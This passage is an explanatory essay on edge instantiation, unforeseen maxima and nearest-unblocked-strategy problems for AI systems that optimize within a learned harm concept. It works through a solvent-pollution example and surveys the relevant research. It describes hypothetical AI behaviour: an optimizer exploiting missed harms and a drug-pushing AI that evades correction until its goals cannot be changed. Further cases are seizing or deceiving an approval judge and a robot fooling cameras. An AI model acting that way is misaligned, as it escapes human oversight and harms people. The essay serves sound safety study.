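# Edge instantiation and unforeseen maxima at the limits of a learned concept of harm

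## Learned harm concepts, unforeseen maxima and edge instantiation

Edge instantiation is a hypothesised problem in the design of advanced AI systems. When a system searches many options for the one that scores highest on some measure, the option it finds tends to be an extreme case, unlike the typical examples its designers had in mind. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in *Edge instantiation* (2016). An unforeseen maximum, a closely related idea, is an option that scores higher than everything the designers considered but that they would not want. Both ideas grew out of criticism of proposals to give a machine one simple goal. They are also relevant to a more cautious design, in which a system learns from examples which actions are harmful and then looks for the best action among those it classifies as harmless.

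### The set-up

The reachable options are the actions or plans that a system can think of, understand and carry out at its present capability. The objective is the quantity that the system tries to maximize. Some reachable options are harmful, meaning that people would judge them harmful if they clearly saw the options and all their effects. The system has no direct access to that judgement, so it relies on a learned harm concept, which is a rule fitted to labelled examples that sorts options into harmful and harmless. The permitted region is everything the rule classes as harmless, and a harmful option inside that region is a missed harm (a false negative). The rule can also forbid harmless options, which makes the system less useful, but the argument about edges depends on missed harms.

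Suppose a factory uses such a system to plan the cleaning of its machines. Each plan uses some amount of an old solvent and some amount of a new one. The waste runs into a river and harms it if the two amounts total more than ten units. People have labelled many plans, spread evenly from zero to twenty units of the old solvent, but none used more than one unit of the new solvent because it was scarce at the time. From these labels the system has learned that a plan is harmless if it uses at most ten units of the old solvent, regardless of how much of the new one it uses. This rule is rarely wrong on the labelled plans, because adding at most one unit of the new solvent rarely pushes the total over the limit. The objective is the amount of cleaning done, and the new solvent cleans twice as well per unit as the old.

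### How present systems acquire a concept of harm

The nearest thing to a learned harm concept in current products is the guard model, a classifier that inspects a chatbot's requests or replies and decides which to block. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on one such model, the developers of Llama Guard and WildGuard collected and annotated texts, while those of Qwen3Guard mixed collected texts with synthetic ones. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers wrote a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that define permitted and restricted content, then generated labelled examples from the rules and trained classifiers on them. Developers also use written principles to shape the behaviour of the main model.

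*HaloGuard 1.0* uses the constitutional approach, with 46 policies, 2,940 subcategories and about 1.26 million training and test records. Its smaller version missed an average of 9.5% of harmful prompts across seven benchmarks, although its developers checked the failures and concluded that most were mislabelled test items. These classifiers judge text, whereas the argument about edges concerns plans and actions. This difference is shrinking because a prompt given to an AI agent can now lead to actions in the world.

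Harm labels cluster on clear cases, partly because annotators agree on them. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, counts a text as belonging to a harmful category when at least 60% of annotators put it there, and treats near-unanimous ratings as the sign of a clear case. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) deliberately collected borderline prompts that a strong guard model had got wrong. Annotator agreement on these prompts was only 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, and it was highest on the prompts that people found completely harmful or completely safe. AI annotators also disagree, and *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) traces their conflicts to mistakes in following the task, gaps in the policy, and real differences in values.

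A developer who wants reliable labels therefore has a reason to drop the doubtful ones. *ForeSight* (2026), which describes a method for detecting harmful outputs early, acknowledges that unanimous labels are more reliable but may leave out ambiguous cases near the border. *Bielik Guard* keeps the percentages as graded labels so that the model learns where people disagreed.

The way developers gather examples adds a second bias, towards common cases. As *HaloGuard 1.0* points out, collected datasets carry over the phrasing and mix of topics of their sources. Freely generated synthetic prompts tend to be clean and uniform, and many synthetic sets contain too few harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. To address this, the HaloGuard team wrote a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory, with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent.

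Work like this sharpens the line between harmful and harmless where somebody thought to draw it, but it helps much less with options that nobody has thought of. A case missing from the labels may not be borderline at all, and people might condemn it at a glance if they saw it.

### Unforeseen maxima

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on a reference site that covers AI alignment, puts the difficulty in a formula. Let $U$ be the objective that a programmer gives the system and $V$ the programmer's own standard of what is good. The programmer considers a set of options $\Pi_N$. The system searches a different and usually larger set, $\Pi_M$. An unforeseen maximum exists when

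$$\underset{\pi_i \in \Pi_N}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_i] = \pi_1, \qquad \underset{\pi_k \in \Pi_M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_k] = \pi_0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_0] \ll \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1].$$

Here "argmax" is the option with the highest value, and $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$ is the expected score if the system carries out option $\pi$. The option $\pi_1$ scores best among those the programmer thought of, and it is a good option. But the system searches a different set of options, in which $\pi_0$ scores best even though it is far worse than $\pi_1$ by the programmer's own standard. The programmer may have judged every option in $\Pi_N$ correctly, and the problem comes entirely from the options that $\Pi_N$ left out.

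Arbital adds a psychological reason to expect such omissions. People looking for ways to reach a goal tend to think of ones they would like, so a strange and unpleasant route to a high score may never occur to them. If $\Pi_N$ stands for the options open to the system during development, the same formula describes a context disaster, in which a system behaves well during development but badly once it has more options or more capability.

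A learned harm concept changes only the search space, which is now the permitted part of $\Pi_M$. If the concept were right about every reachable option, an unforeseen maximum could still be useless or silly, but it could not be harmful. Harm follows only if the top-scoring permitted option is a harm the concept missed.

The standard example of an unforeseen maximum comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes an artificial agent with a drive like curiosity. The agent stores everything it observes and keeps improving a program that compresses the record, earning a reward proportional to the number of bits each improvement saves. It would earn a large reward for discovering Newton's law of gravity, because one short formula replaces many separate observations of falling apples. It would earn nothing for watching a dark room, which is already predictable,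 or a screen of white noise, which no program can compress. On this view, science, art and jokes are by-products of the drive.

Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, which The New Atlantis (2009) covered live. According to Arbital, his talk proposed compression gain as the best and most moral goal for an AI, and Yudkowsky replied from the audience that an agent with this goal could instead build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros and later reveals the key. The stream looks like noise until the key arrives, when it can be compressed to almost nothing. The agent can collect this enormous gain repeatedly, without limit. In the formula, $\pi_1$ is "do art and science" and $\pi_0$ is "run the device".

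Arbital's account is a critic's, and Schmidhuber made a smaller claim in the 2008 paper. He wrote that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and he recommended curiosity as a built-in aid when outside rewards are rare. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, still pursue curiosity as an aid, using it to judge which tasks or data are promising.

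The objection also depends on how the agent measures compression. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, worked through a version due to Steve Rayhawk. A generator stretches a secret seed of $n$ bits into a random-looking sequence of $2^n$ bits, and the agent then learns the seed. If the measure counts only the length of the compressing program and ignores its running time, the agent gains nothing, because a short program that tries every possible seed would already have compressed the sequence. If the measure adds a small (logarithmic) penalty for running time, the gain is tiny. But Schmidhuber meant his principle for agents with limited computing power, which cannot try every seed, and Looks concluded that the objection stands for them. He suggested weighting the data by importance in advance, so that such sequences would count for nothing.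 The bad maximum is therefore not inevitable, since it came from a detail of the measure that looked harmless when people were thinking about art and science.

### Smiles and edge instantiation

An older dispute also involves learned concepts. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that simple machines should first learn to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reward them and unhappiness would punish them. Hibbard offered this in place of written laws such as Asimov's, because he feared that a super-intelligent machine would look for loopholes in them. He also warned against reducing the values to a single number such as average happiness, which might reward a machine for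 the deaths of unhappy people.

Yudkowsky discussed the proposal in a 2006 draft book chapter, asking whether a network trained on smiling people would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile, and whether a powerful enough machine would end up tiling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the assumptions contradictory, arguing that a machine clever enough to control a galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face, as even simple networks can learn to do.

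Being able to tell two things apart does not settle whether they belong in the same class, though. A visitor to the Louvre knows that the Mona Lisa is paint and may still say that she is smiling. Yudkowsky made this point in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. Suppose the labels mark some human smiles as positive and some frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative. A rule that includes molecular smileys and a rule that excludes them both fit those labels perfectly. Even for black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ possible concepts, since a concept can include or exclude each image independently. Which concept a machine learns depends on how it generalises, and the labels alone cannot determine that.

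This shows that a bad rule can fit the labels, but not that a capable learner would choose one, and the two sides still disagree about whether it would.

Yudkowsky (2006), in the email *Re: Two draft papers*, argued that some labels cannot be obtained in time. A young and weak machine cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody corrects it for making one, and by the time it can, correction comes too late. *Magical Categories* has an example closer to harm. No number of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would teach a machine whether switching off a patient's life support is murder, because no one then was on life support and the considerations that matter to the case played no part in producing the labels.

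The smiles example also contains a second failure. According to the essay, even a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile might wire people's faces into permanent grins. The objective is wrong there, even though the concept is accurate. A learned harm concept is supposed to catch that kind of plan, so the relevant failure is the first one, in which the concept itself gives the wrong answer on a case not covered in training.

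In a 2016 talk at Stanford, published as *AI Alignment* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked, Yudkowsky explained that the faces are tiny because the best way to make as many smiles as possible is to make each one as small as possible. Nobody asked for small smiles, but maximising their number shrinks each one to the smallest size that still counts as a smile. The result looks perverse to the machine's makers, but on this account ordinary optimisation produces it, with no malice and no misreading of the instructions.

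Edge instantiation and unforeseen maxima overlap but differ. An unforeseen maximum is one the designers did not think of, while edge instantiation concerns options that lie at an extreme. Once Yudkowsky had described molecular smileys to Hibbard, they were no longer unforeseen, but they were still as extreme as before. An unforeseen maximum could also be something ordinary that the designers overlooked. The claim of edge instantiation is that such cases will be the exception, because hard search tends to end at extremes, which are what people are worst at imagining.

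The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the wider family of these failures its best-known name, "perverse instantiation", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used it to mean satisfying a goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who set it. John Danaher describes Bostrom's main example in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A machine told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles. If it is told to do this without touching the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Bostrom allowed that the machine might understand what its programmers had meant, but its goal would still be smiles, so it would have no reason to follow their intentions for their own sake.

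In *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, Wolf-Brenner points out a drawback of defining the problem by intentions. People use AI largely to find solutions they have not thought of. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, its Move 37 in the second game astonished everyone, including its makers, and the program itself put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. If every unplanned route to a goal violates someone's intentions, that move was a perverse instantiation, which seems absurd. Arbital's formula avoids this difficulty because it requires both that the option was missing from the designers' list and that it is much worse by their own standard. Move 37 met only the first condition. For a harm concept the standard is narrower still, and a surprising option matters only if it does harm.

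### Three senses of "edge"

The word "edge" covers three different things in these discussions, and they can come apart.

"Edge" can mean the end of the range of reachable options, such as the most solvent a factory can buy or the smallest face anyone can build out of molecules. A car at top speed is at an edge in this sense, yet people have seen and judged plenty of speeding.

The limit of a learned concept can also mean the boundary of the permitted region, where the learned rule's classification changes from harmless to harmful. Questions about the safe dose of a common medicine may fall close to that boundary, though they are neither rare nor extreme.

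The limits of a learned concept can also mean the end of the range that the labels covered. Taylor and colleagues (2016) made "inductive ambiguity identification" a research topic of its own. The aim is to train a system to notice and report cases whose classification the training data leave open. Being outside the labeled range is not in itself a sign of harm. For example, a new style of painting may resemble nothing in any training set and still be harmless.

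The argument about learned harm concepts is strongest where all three matter at once, as they do in the solvent example. The best plan that the rule permits uses ten units of the old solvent, the most allowed, and all the new solvent that the factory can get, even if that is far more than the single unit in the labels. The danger shrinks if any part of this changes. If the factory needed only a little cleaning, a plan well inside the true limit would be enough, and the system would have no reason to go up to the rule's limit. If the labels had covered large amounts of the new solvent, they would have shown that it counts towards the total. And if the factory could still buy only one unit of the new solvent, the best permitted plan would exceed the river's limit by one unit.

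## The case that the best permitted option lies at the edge

Even when the factory can buy only one unit of the new solvent, its system chooses a plan that harms the river. Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both gave general reasons to expect results like this from a system that searches hard. Russell gave his in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a contribution to an online discussion at Edge.org. Applied to a system with a learned concept of harm, their claims give the following argument.

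1. The system looks for the permitted option with the highest score, and it searches well.
2. On many kinds of problem, the option with the highest score lies at an extreme of the range of options.
3. The objective depends on only some of the variables that matter to people, and maximizing it will often push the others to extreme values unless something constrains them.
4. People cannot convey everything they care about completely and correctly, so the learned harm concept wrongly permits some harmful options.
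5. Some of these missed harms score higher than any harmless option, because avoiding harm takes resources or rules out short cuts.
6. If people forbid a harm they have noticed, the best remaining option is often a similar one that the new rule does not cover.

The best permitted option therefore tends to be both extreme and harmful, and correcting the harm concept one case at a time will not change this.

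Yudkowsky made the claim about extremes. The claim about unconstrained variables comes from Russell, who compared the result to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In a later essay, *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell added that people have very little chance of specifying AI systems' objectives completely and correctly once the systems leave the laboratory or artificial settings such as a Go board. He was writing about objectives, but labelled examples of harm are also an attempt to specify what people want, and they can be incomplete in the same way.

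The conclusion depends on the fifth premise, which discussions of edge instantiation often leave unstated. If harm were unrelated to the score, the best permitted option would be no more likely to be harmful than a permitted option picked at random.

### Why the best option touches a limit

An active constraint is a limit that the best option reaches, so loosening it would allow a higher score. A traveller who wants to take as much luggage as possible packs up to the airline's weight allowance, and would pack more if the airline raised it. The allowance is not active for a traveller who needs only a change of clothes.

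In the solvent example, let $a$ be the amount of old solvent in a plan and $b$ the amount of new solvent. The system has to

$$\text{maximize } a+2b \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le a \le 10, \quad 0 \le b \le 1.$$

The learned rule sets the limit on $a$ and the supply sets the limit on $b$, so the available plans form a rectangle. At any point inside it, adding a little of either solvent raises the score, so no plan in the interior can be the best. On the side where $a = 10$, adding new solvent still raises the score until $b$ reaches 1, and on the side where $b = 1$, adding old solvent raises it until $a$ reaches 10. The best plan is therefore at the corner where $a = 10$ and $b = 1$, where both limits are active.

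Similar reasoning applies to any linear objective on a bounded region with flat sides. A linear objective changes at a constant rate in any given direction, so a direction that raises the score keeps raising it until the system reaches a limit. The system can then move along that limit, in a direction that does not lower the score, until it meets another, and so on until it reaches a corner. At least one corner is therefore always among the best options. At least as many limits meet at a corner as there are variables, so with a thousand variables at least a thousand limits meet there, and any of them that represent a judgement about harm need to be right.

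The best option can lie on the boundary even when the objective is not linear. If more of something always raises the score, the system will keep adding it until it reaches a limit. If each addition raises the score by less than the last, the best option may lie partway along a side instead of at a corner.

The limit that stops the system may have nothing to do with harm. Suppose the factory can obtain only 8 units of the old solvent. The best plan is then $a = 8$, $b = 1$, which puts 9 units into the river and does no damage, so the flaw in the learned rule has no effect. But if the factory can obtain 9.5 units, the best plan puts 10.5 units into the river and harms it, even though the system never reaches the learned limit of 10. The flaw matters only if a correct rule would have stopped the system sooner.

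### An accurate rule with a harmful optimum

With the original supply, the best permitted plan, $a = 10$ and $b = 1$, scores 12 and puts 11 units into the river.

By ordinary standards the learned rule is good. The labelled plans fill a rectangle 20 units long and 1 unit high, with an area of 20. The rule is wrong only about plans that use at most 10 units of old solvent but more than 10 units in total. These fill a triangle with an area of 0.5, so the rule is right on 97.5% of the labelled plans. It never forbids a harmless plan, since any plan with more than 10 units of old solvent is harmful. The permitted plans have an area of 10, so only 5% of them are harmful.

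A permitted plan picked at random would harm the river one time in twenty, but the system harms it every time because it picks the permitted plan with the highest score. The best harmless plan, $a = 9$ and $b = 1$, scores 11. The score equals the total load plus $b$, and $b$ is at most 1, so any plan that scores more than 11 must have a load of more than 10, which harms the river. The chosen plan lies within the range that the labels covered, which is one reason to treat the problem separately from distribution shift.

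The share of missed harms is therefore a poor predictor of what a maximizer will do. A single missed harm is enough to make the best permitted option harmful, if it scores higher than every harmless option. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues proved results of this kind in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), for an agent whose values differ slightly from those of the people it serves. In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. The agent assigns the same values to the first three settings but values the crash at 1, so it chooses the crash.

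In a world with finitely many states, none of which people consider perfect, one such mistake is enough to produce the worst outcome, however many states there are. If people do consider some states perfect, it takes more mistakes, because the agent has to be wrong about every one of those states as well as overvalue the worst one. For a continuous world, Cross and colleagues add a spike to the human values at the worst state. The spike can be as thin as they like, so a test that requires anything less than perfect average agreement can't rule it out.

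These proofs show that such values can exist, but not how likely training is to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, say their spike is not particularly natural, and expect the most natural values that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The solvent rule is a more ordinary mistake because it leaves out a variable that seldom mattered in the labels.

A small error in the size of a reward can have a similar effect. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can receive a large reward $M$ at its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can receive $M$ again. The agent actually maximizes a proxy, which matches the true reward everywhere except at an intermediate state on the way to the goal, where the proxy gives $M/20$. The agent does best under this proxy by staying in the intermediate state permanently.

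### How a search selects errors

The solvent rule is sometimes too loose and never too tight, but a maximizer isn't safe even when the errors are balanced. Suppose the system estimates how much waste a river can take, and the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If the objective rises with the amount of waste, the system discharges as much as the estimate allows. It exceeds the true limit whenever the estimate is too high, which is half the time.

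Better labels do not change that proportion as long as the errors stay balanced. If the estimate is always within 1% of the truth, the system still crosses the true limit half the time, but never by more than 1%. How much this matters depends on the harm. A river that can take 10 units may suffer very little from 10.1, but a bridge loaded slightly past its breaking point collapses.

The odds get worse when the system has several routes to choose from. Suppose the factory can send its waste to any one of ten rivers, all equally convenient and all with the same true limit, and the system has made a separate estimate for each. It will choose the river with the highest estimate, because that river allows the most cleaning. The choice is safe only if all ten estimates are too low. If the errors are independent, the chance of breaking the true limit is

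$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{1024} \approx 99.9\%.$$

The size of the excess also grows with the number of options. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the largest of ten lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations in the permissive direction. This is a selection effect. A search for high scores picks out the options on which the harm concept is too permissive, so the estimate the system acts on is almost always biased, even though no individual estimate is.

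The result depends on both assumptions. The chance falls back to one half if all ten estimates share the same error, perhaps because they rest on the same faulty measurement, or if one river is so convenient that the system would choose it regardless of the estimates. A learned harm concept is usually a single model, so its errors on similar options are probably correlated, and ten variants of one plan may count as little more than one option. Ten very different ways of reaching the same goal are closer to the independent case.

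### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) uses a mathematical model to explain Russell's claim about unconstrained variables. A system has no obvious reason to change a variable that doesn't affect its score, but in the model, everything that people value competes for the same limited resources.

The model describes the state of the world by $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and people prefer more of every attribute. A state is feasible if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost function $C$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value, $m_i$. People give a robot a proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and rises with each of those. The robot then keeps changing the world to bring the proxy to its highest feasible value.

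Theorem 1 states that if this process settles at some state $s^*$, then every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its minimum:

$$s^*_k = m_k \quad \text{for every unmentioned attribute } k.$$

To prove this, suppose the best state left some attribute that the proxy leaves out above its minimum. The robot could lower that attribute slightly without changing the proxy, and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy does count. The proxy would rise, so the original state could not have been the best one.

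The proof assumes that every attribute uses up resources. If preserving something people value takes no resources, the robot gains nothing by sacrificing it, and the theorem gives no reason to expect its loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also remark that the outcome is unsurprising and may not be suboptimal, since the minimum might be tolerable. Their Theorem 2 therefore gives two conditions under which the result is certain to be bad. The first, which they call compactness, is that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than any chosen level of utility. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives human utility below any chosen level.

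In the paper's example, a system recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and they value the sum of the four. The squares of these amounts can add up to at most 100. If no amount can fall below zero, the best possible total is 20, with 5 for each attribute. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7 for each of those, nothing for diversity or well-being, and a total of about 14. In the simulation, the total rises at first and then drops, so an early test would have made the system look good.

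A harm concept fits into this model if it sets a floor for each attribute it protects. The floor replaces the attribute's natural minimum, and the proof still holds. Attributes that the harm concept protects but the objective ignores then fall exactly to their floors, so any mistake in setting a floor directly affects the outcome. Attributes that neither covers fall as far as they physically can.

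In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts Theorem 1 but criticises the model, partly because it covers only what he calls subset proxies, which count some of the relevant features and omit the rest. The solvent rule is a subset proxy for the load on the river, since it counts the old solvent and leaves out the new. A proxy could also count all the right features but give them the wrong weights, or count a different feature that is correlated with the one people care about. Neth shows that Theorem 1 extends to this last kind, because its proof does not require true utility to rise with the features in the proxy.

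He also argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is both too weak and too strong. Suppose people care about happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ and value their sum. Resources limit the two to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and neither can go below zero. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends at about $x = 4.25$, $y = 0$. If the world began with 3 units of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it began with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to settle whether optimization leaves people worse off than before. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, although a proxy can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

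Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some feature the proxy omits is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. The condition is plausible for many things that a harm concept might overlook, such as clean water, but it has to hold for the particular feature overlooked. The result also concerns only the long run, and the model does not show how much optimization it takes before the damage begins.

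Cross and colleagues studied what happens when a proxy includes the right attributes but weights them wrongly. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and, like its owners, cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Its budget is fixed, so it can buy better ingredients only by serving fewer meals. Cross and colleagues proved that for any point on the feasible frontier, where neither attribute can rise without the other falling, some weighting of the two leads the agent there. One of those points sacrifices satisfaction entirely. A proxy that includes everything people value can therefore still lead to an extreme outcome, although how bad the outcome can be depends on the shape of the feasible region.

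### Nearest unblocked strategies

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* says that when people forbid a harmful plan, the next-best plan may be a very similar one that the prohibition does not quite cover. Its example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and they penalize every drug on the official list. It considers inventing an unlisted drug, and they penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people. It then plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, later to pay humans to do so, and later still to persuade people through advertising to take it voluntarily.

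After the programmers have penalized all of these, the AI goes back to the rubbish and everything seems well. It keeps growing more capable until the programmers can no longer change its goals against its will. It then finds one more option, altering human brains to produce extreme quantities of their own opiates.

In round $i$, the AI's goal is $U_i$ and the best option it can find is $X_i$. People dislike $X_i$, so they add a penalty $P_i$, which gives a new goal $U_{i+1}$. The AI's behaviour then looks acceptable until its range of options expands and it finds $X_{i+1}$, which is much like $X_i$ but just escapes the penalty.

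The same thing can happen in the solvent example even if the range of options stays fixed. Suppose people see that the plan with $a = 10$ and $b = 1$ is harmful, and they forbid it along with every plan that cuts each solvent by less than 0.1 units. The best remaining plan is $a = 9.9$, $b = 1$, which still puts 10.9 units into the river. If people keep forbidding a square of this size below each new best plan, they need thirty prohibitions, each prompted by a harmful plan, before the best score comes down to 11. Six plans then tie for best, and five of them are still harmful. A learner that inferred after a few corrections that both solvents count towards the total would need far fewer prohibitions.

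Arbital lists three preconditions for the problem. The AI must choose actions for their consequences, or run some other search in which a substitute can satisfy the same criterion as the blocked option. The domain must be too rich for people to be sure they have described all the relevant neighbours of that option. And the AI must lack an exact criterion of what people value in the domain. Chess meets the second condition, since nobody can list all the good moves, but not the third, since a program can have a perfect test for checkmate.

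The article's main argument that real domains meet these conditions is that simple words can stand for complicated sets. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules poisonous to humans has a very irregular shape. A list of known poisons, or a modest number of labelled examples, may not determine that shape. People also exploit gaps of this kind. When a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a similar one that barely complies with the wording.

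The alignment researcher Paul Christiano largely agreed in the comments, but took the problem as evidence against designs that maximize an explicit goal while avoiding a list of bad methods. He thought such a system looked "totally doomed", so he did not expect sensible developers to build one. The article's author replied that their real disagreement might be over whether advanced agents will maximize anything over a rich set of options, and expected that such agents would. A learned harm concept is less crude than a list of penalties because it is supposed to generalize from its examples, but a system that maximizes an objective within the permitted region still meets the first precondition.

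Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that discovered new concepts and rules of thumb. Lenat had used it in the early 1980s to design fleets for a science-fiction wargame tournament. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the program simulated a battle, analysed the result, adjusted the fleets and tried again. It found, for example, that ships could easily carry enough armour to protect them against energy guns. The resulting fleet won the tournament, though it looked bizarre to the organisers.

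One of Eurisko's tricks was to use warships as fuel tenders. The rules required each fleet to keep a certain share of its tonnage away from the battle as tenders. When ships at the front suffered moderate damage, they swapped places with the fresh warships behind them. The rules explicitly allowed such swaps, but players had only ever used them in desperation. The organisers made swapping slower for the 1982 tournament, but Lenat reported that the revised rules created more loopholes than they removed. In one new design, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it would not reduce the agility of the rest of the fleet.

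It is unclear how much of this the program did itself. Lenat credited himself with 60% of the winning solution and Eurisko with 40%, and *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, an online discussion of the episode, suggests that even 40% was probably too generous. The doubt matters less for this argument than for the history of AI, because a person and a program together found a neighbouring loophole after the organisers had closed one, in a game whose rules fitted into a book.

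### When the argument fails

The argument does not apply if the objective peaks inside the permitted region. Suppose the factory has a delicate machine, and the best mixture for cleaning it is 4 units of old solvent and half a unit of new. The system chooses $a = 4$, $b = 0.5$, which puts 4.5 units into the river. No constraint is active, and the errors in the learned rule do not affect the choice. Many everyday tasks have a moderate target like this.

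A moderate target can still produce an extreme if the outcome is uncertain, as *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out in response to Russell's claim. Imagine an AI that should keep the output of a factory, $v$, at 15 widgets, and that loses points according to the square of any deviation. Its expected score under a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-(v-15)^2 \mid \pi\right] = -\operatorname{Var}(v \mid \pi) - \left(\mathbb{E}[v \mid \pi] - 15\right)^2.$$

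The system can bring the last term to zero by doing its job normally. But the variance term keeps improving as the output becomes more predictable, which the system could achieve by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers or removing people who might interfere. The average output stays ordinary while its variance becomes extremely small. The gain from each further reduction can be no larger than the remaining variance, so even a small penalty for drastic measures might outweigh it. Without such a penalty, a maximizer would take those measures for even a tiny gain.

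Harmful options may also fail to improve performance. Poisoning someone does not help an assistant format a document, so a concept of harm that failed to rule out poisoning would not lead the assistant to choose it. In the solvent example, if the factory drew its own clean water from the same stretch of river, cleaning that water might cost more than the factory gained by polluting. The argument is strongest for tasks where safety competes directly with performance, such as cutting costs or finishing work sooner.

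In a small enough domain, people can check every option. Noughts and crosses has only nine squares, so a designer who forbids a program to play in the centre can confirm that no other square serves the same purpose. The designers of the two-switch railway could inspect all four settings and forbid any that cause a crash. Checking every option soon becomes impractical as the domain grows. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so a railway with thirty switches has more than a billion.

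Finally, a system that has learned the limit exactly will choose a plan at the edge without doing harm. If the solvent system had learned that the total must not exceed 10, it would choose $a = 9$, $b = 1$ and use all of the river's capacity. That leaves no room for a spill, but the plan itself is harmless. The rule it actually learned misses harms on 2.5% of the labelled range, and only half of those score above 11, the best score a harmless plan can achieve. Correcting that half would be enough to make the system choose a harmless plan. But only about one in eighty labels spread evenly over the range would fall there, so correcting the rule efficiently would mean concentrating labels on high-scoring plans.

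## The case that better models will learn harm well enough

The argument about edges concerns what a search will do if the system's concept of harm is faulty. One reply is that the concept need not stay faulty. On this view, a missed harm is an ordinary failure to generalise from examples, and a more capable learner with better examples would draw the line between harmful and harmless close to where people would. The concept could still be imperfect, as long as no missed harm within the system's reach scored higher than the best harmless option.

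### Burritos and a judge

Christiano gave an early version of this answer in an online exchange with Yudkowsky about an AI that makes burritos. Yudkowsky wanted such an AI to learn a conservative concept, a deliberately narrow rule that covers the approved examples and little else. Christiano thought people could leave this to the learner, provided something settles what counts as a burrito. He considered the project hopeless if people merely hope that the AI will extend the word to new cases as they intend. But suppose a burrito is whatever a certain judging process would accept, given enough time, and people can run that process and reward the AI for its approval. An agent that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" can then earn the reward by making things that fit the concept. Nobody needs to add caution separately, because a doubtful burrito is less likely to earn the reward.

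The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose a planner incurs a large penalty whenever a judge finds harm, and it is uncertain whether the new solvent counts towards the river's limit. A plan that uses a lot of the new solvent risks that penalty, so the planner has a reason to avoid it. This works only if the planner represents its uncertainty. A rule such as $a \le 10$ treats every plan it permits as certainly acceptable, including plans unlike any in the labelled data.

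Yudkowsky objected that an agent that optimizes for approval could seize control of the judge, the machine that gives the ratings, or add a poison that the machine's builders had never heard of. Christiano answered that the judge needs to run on only perhaps 1% of cases, so it can use some fifty times the agent's resources. He said it could also examine the steps of a plan before the agent takes them and inspect the computation that produced the plan. He still called this objection the biggest open problem for his approach, because the agent might find a deception that the judge fails to anticipate.

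The same discussion included a secondhand account of a small robotics example from the researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team showed a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to produce whatever it would recognise as success. The robot held the block where it appeared to the cameras to be in the slot, although it was far away. The team then gave the robot data on its joint positions, and the problem went away. Both sides can use this example, because a search found a flaw in a learned concept and an ordinary improvement in the data fixed it.

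### What would lead a learner to the true solvent rule

In the solvent example the labels already contain evidence against the learned rule. Take all the rules of the form $a + cb \le 10$, where $c$ says how much a unit of new solvent counts. The learned rule has $c = 0$ and the true rule has $c = 1$. With labels spread evenly over the range, the share that contradicts a given $c$ is

$$\frac{|1-c|}{40}.$$

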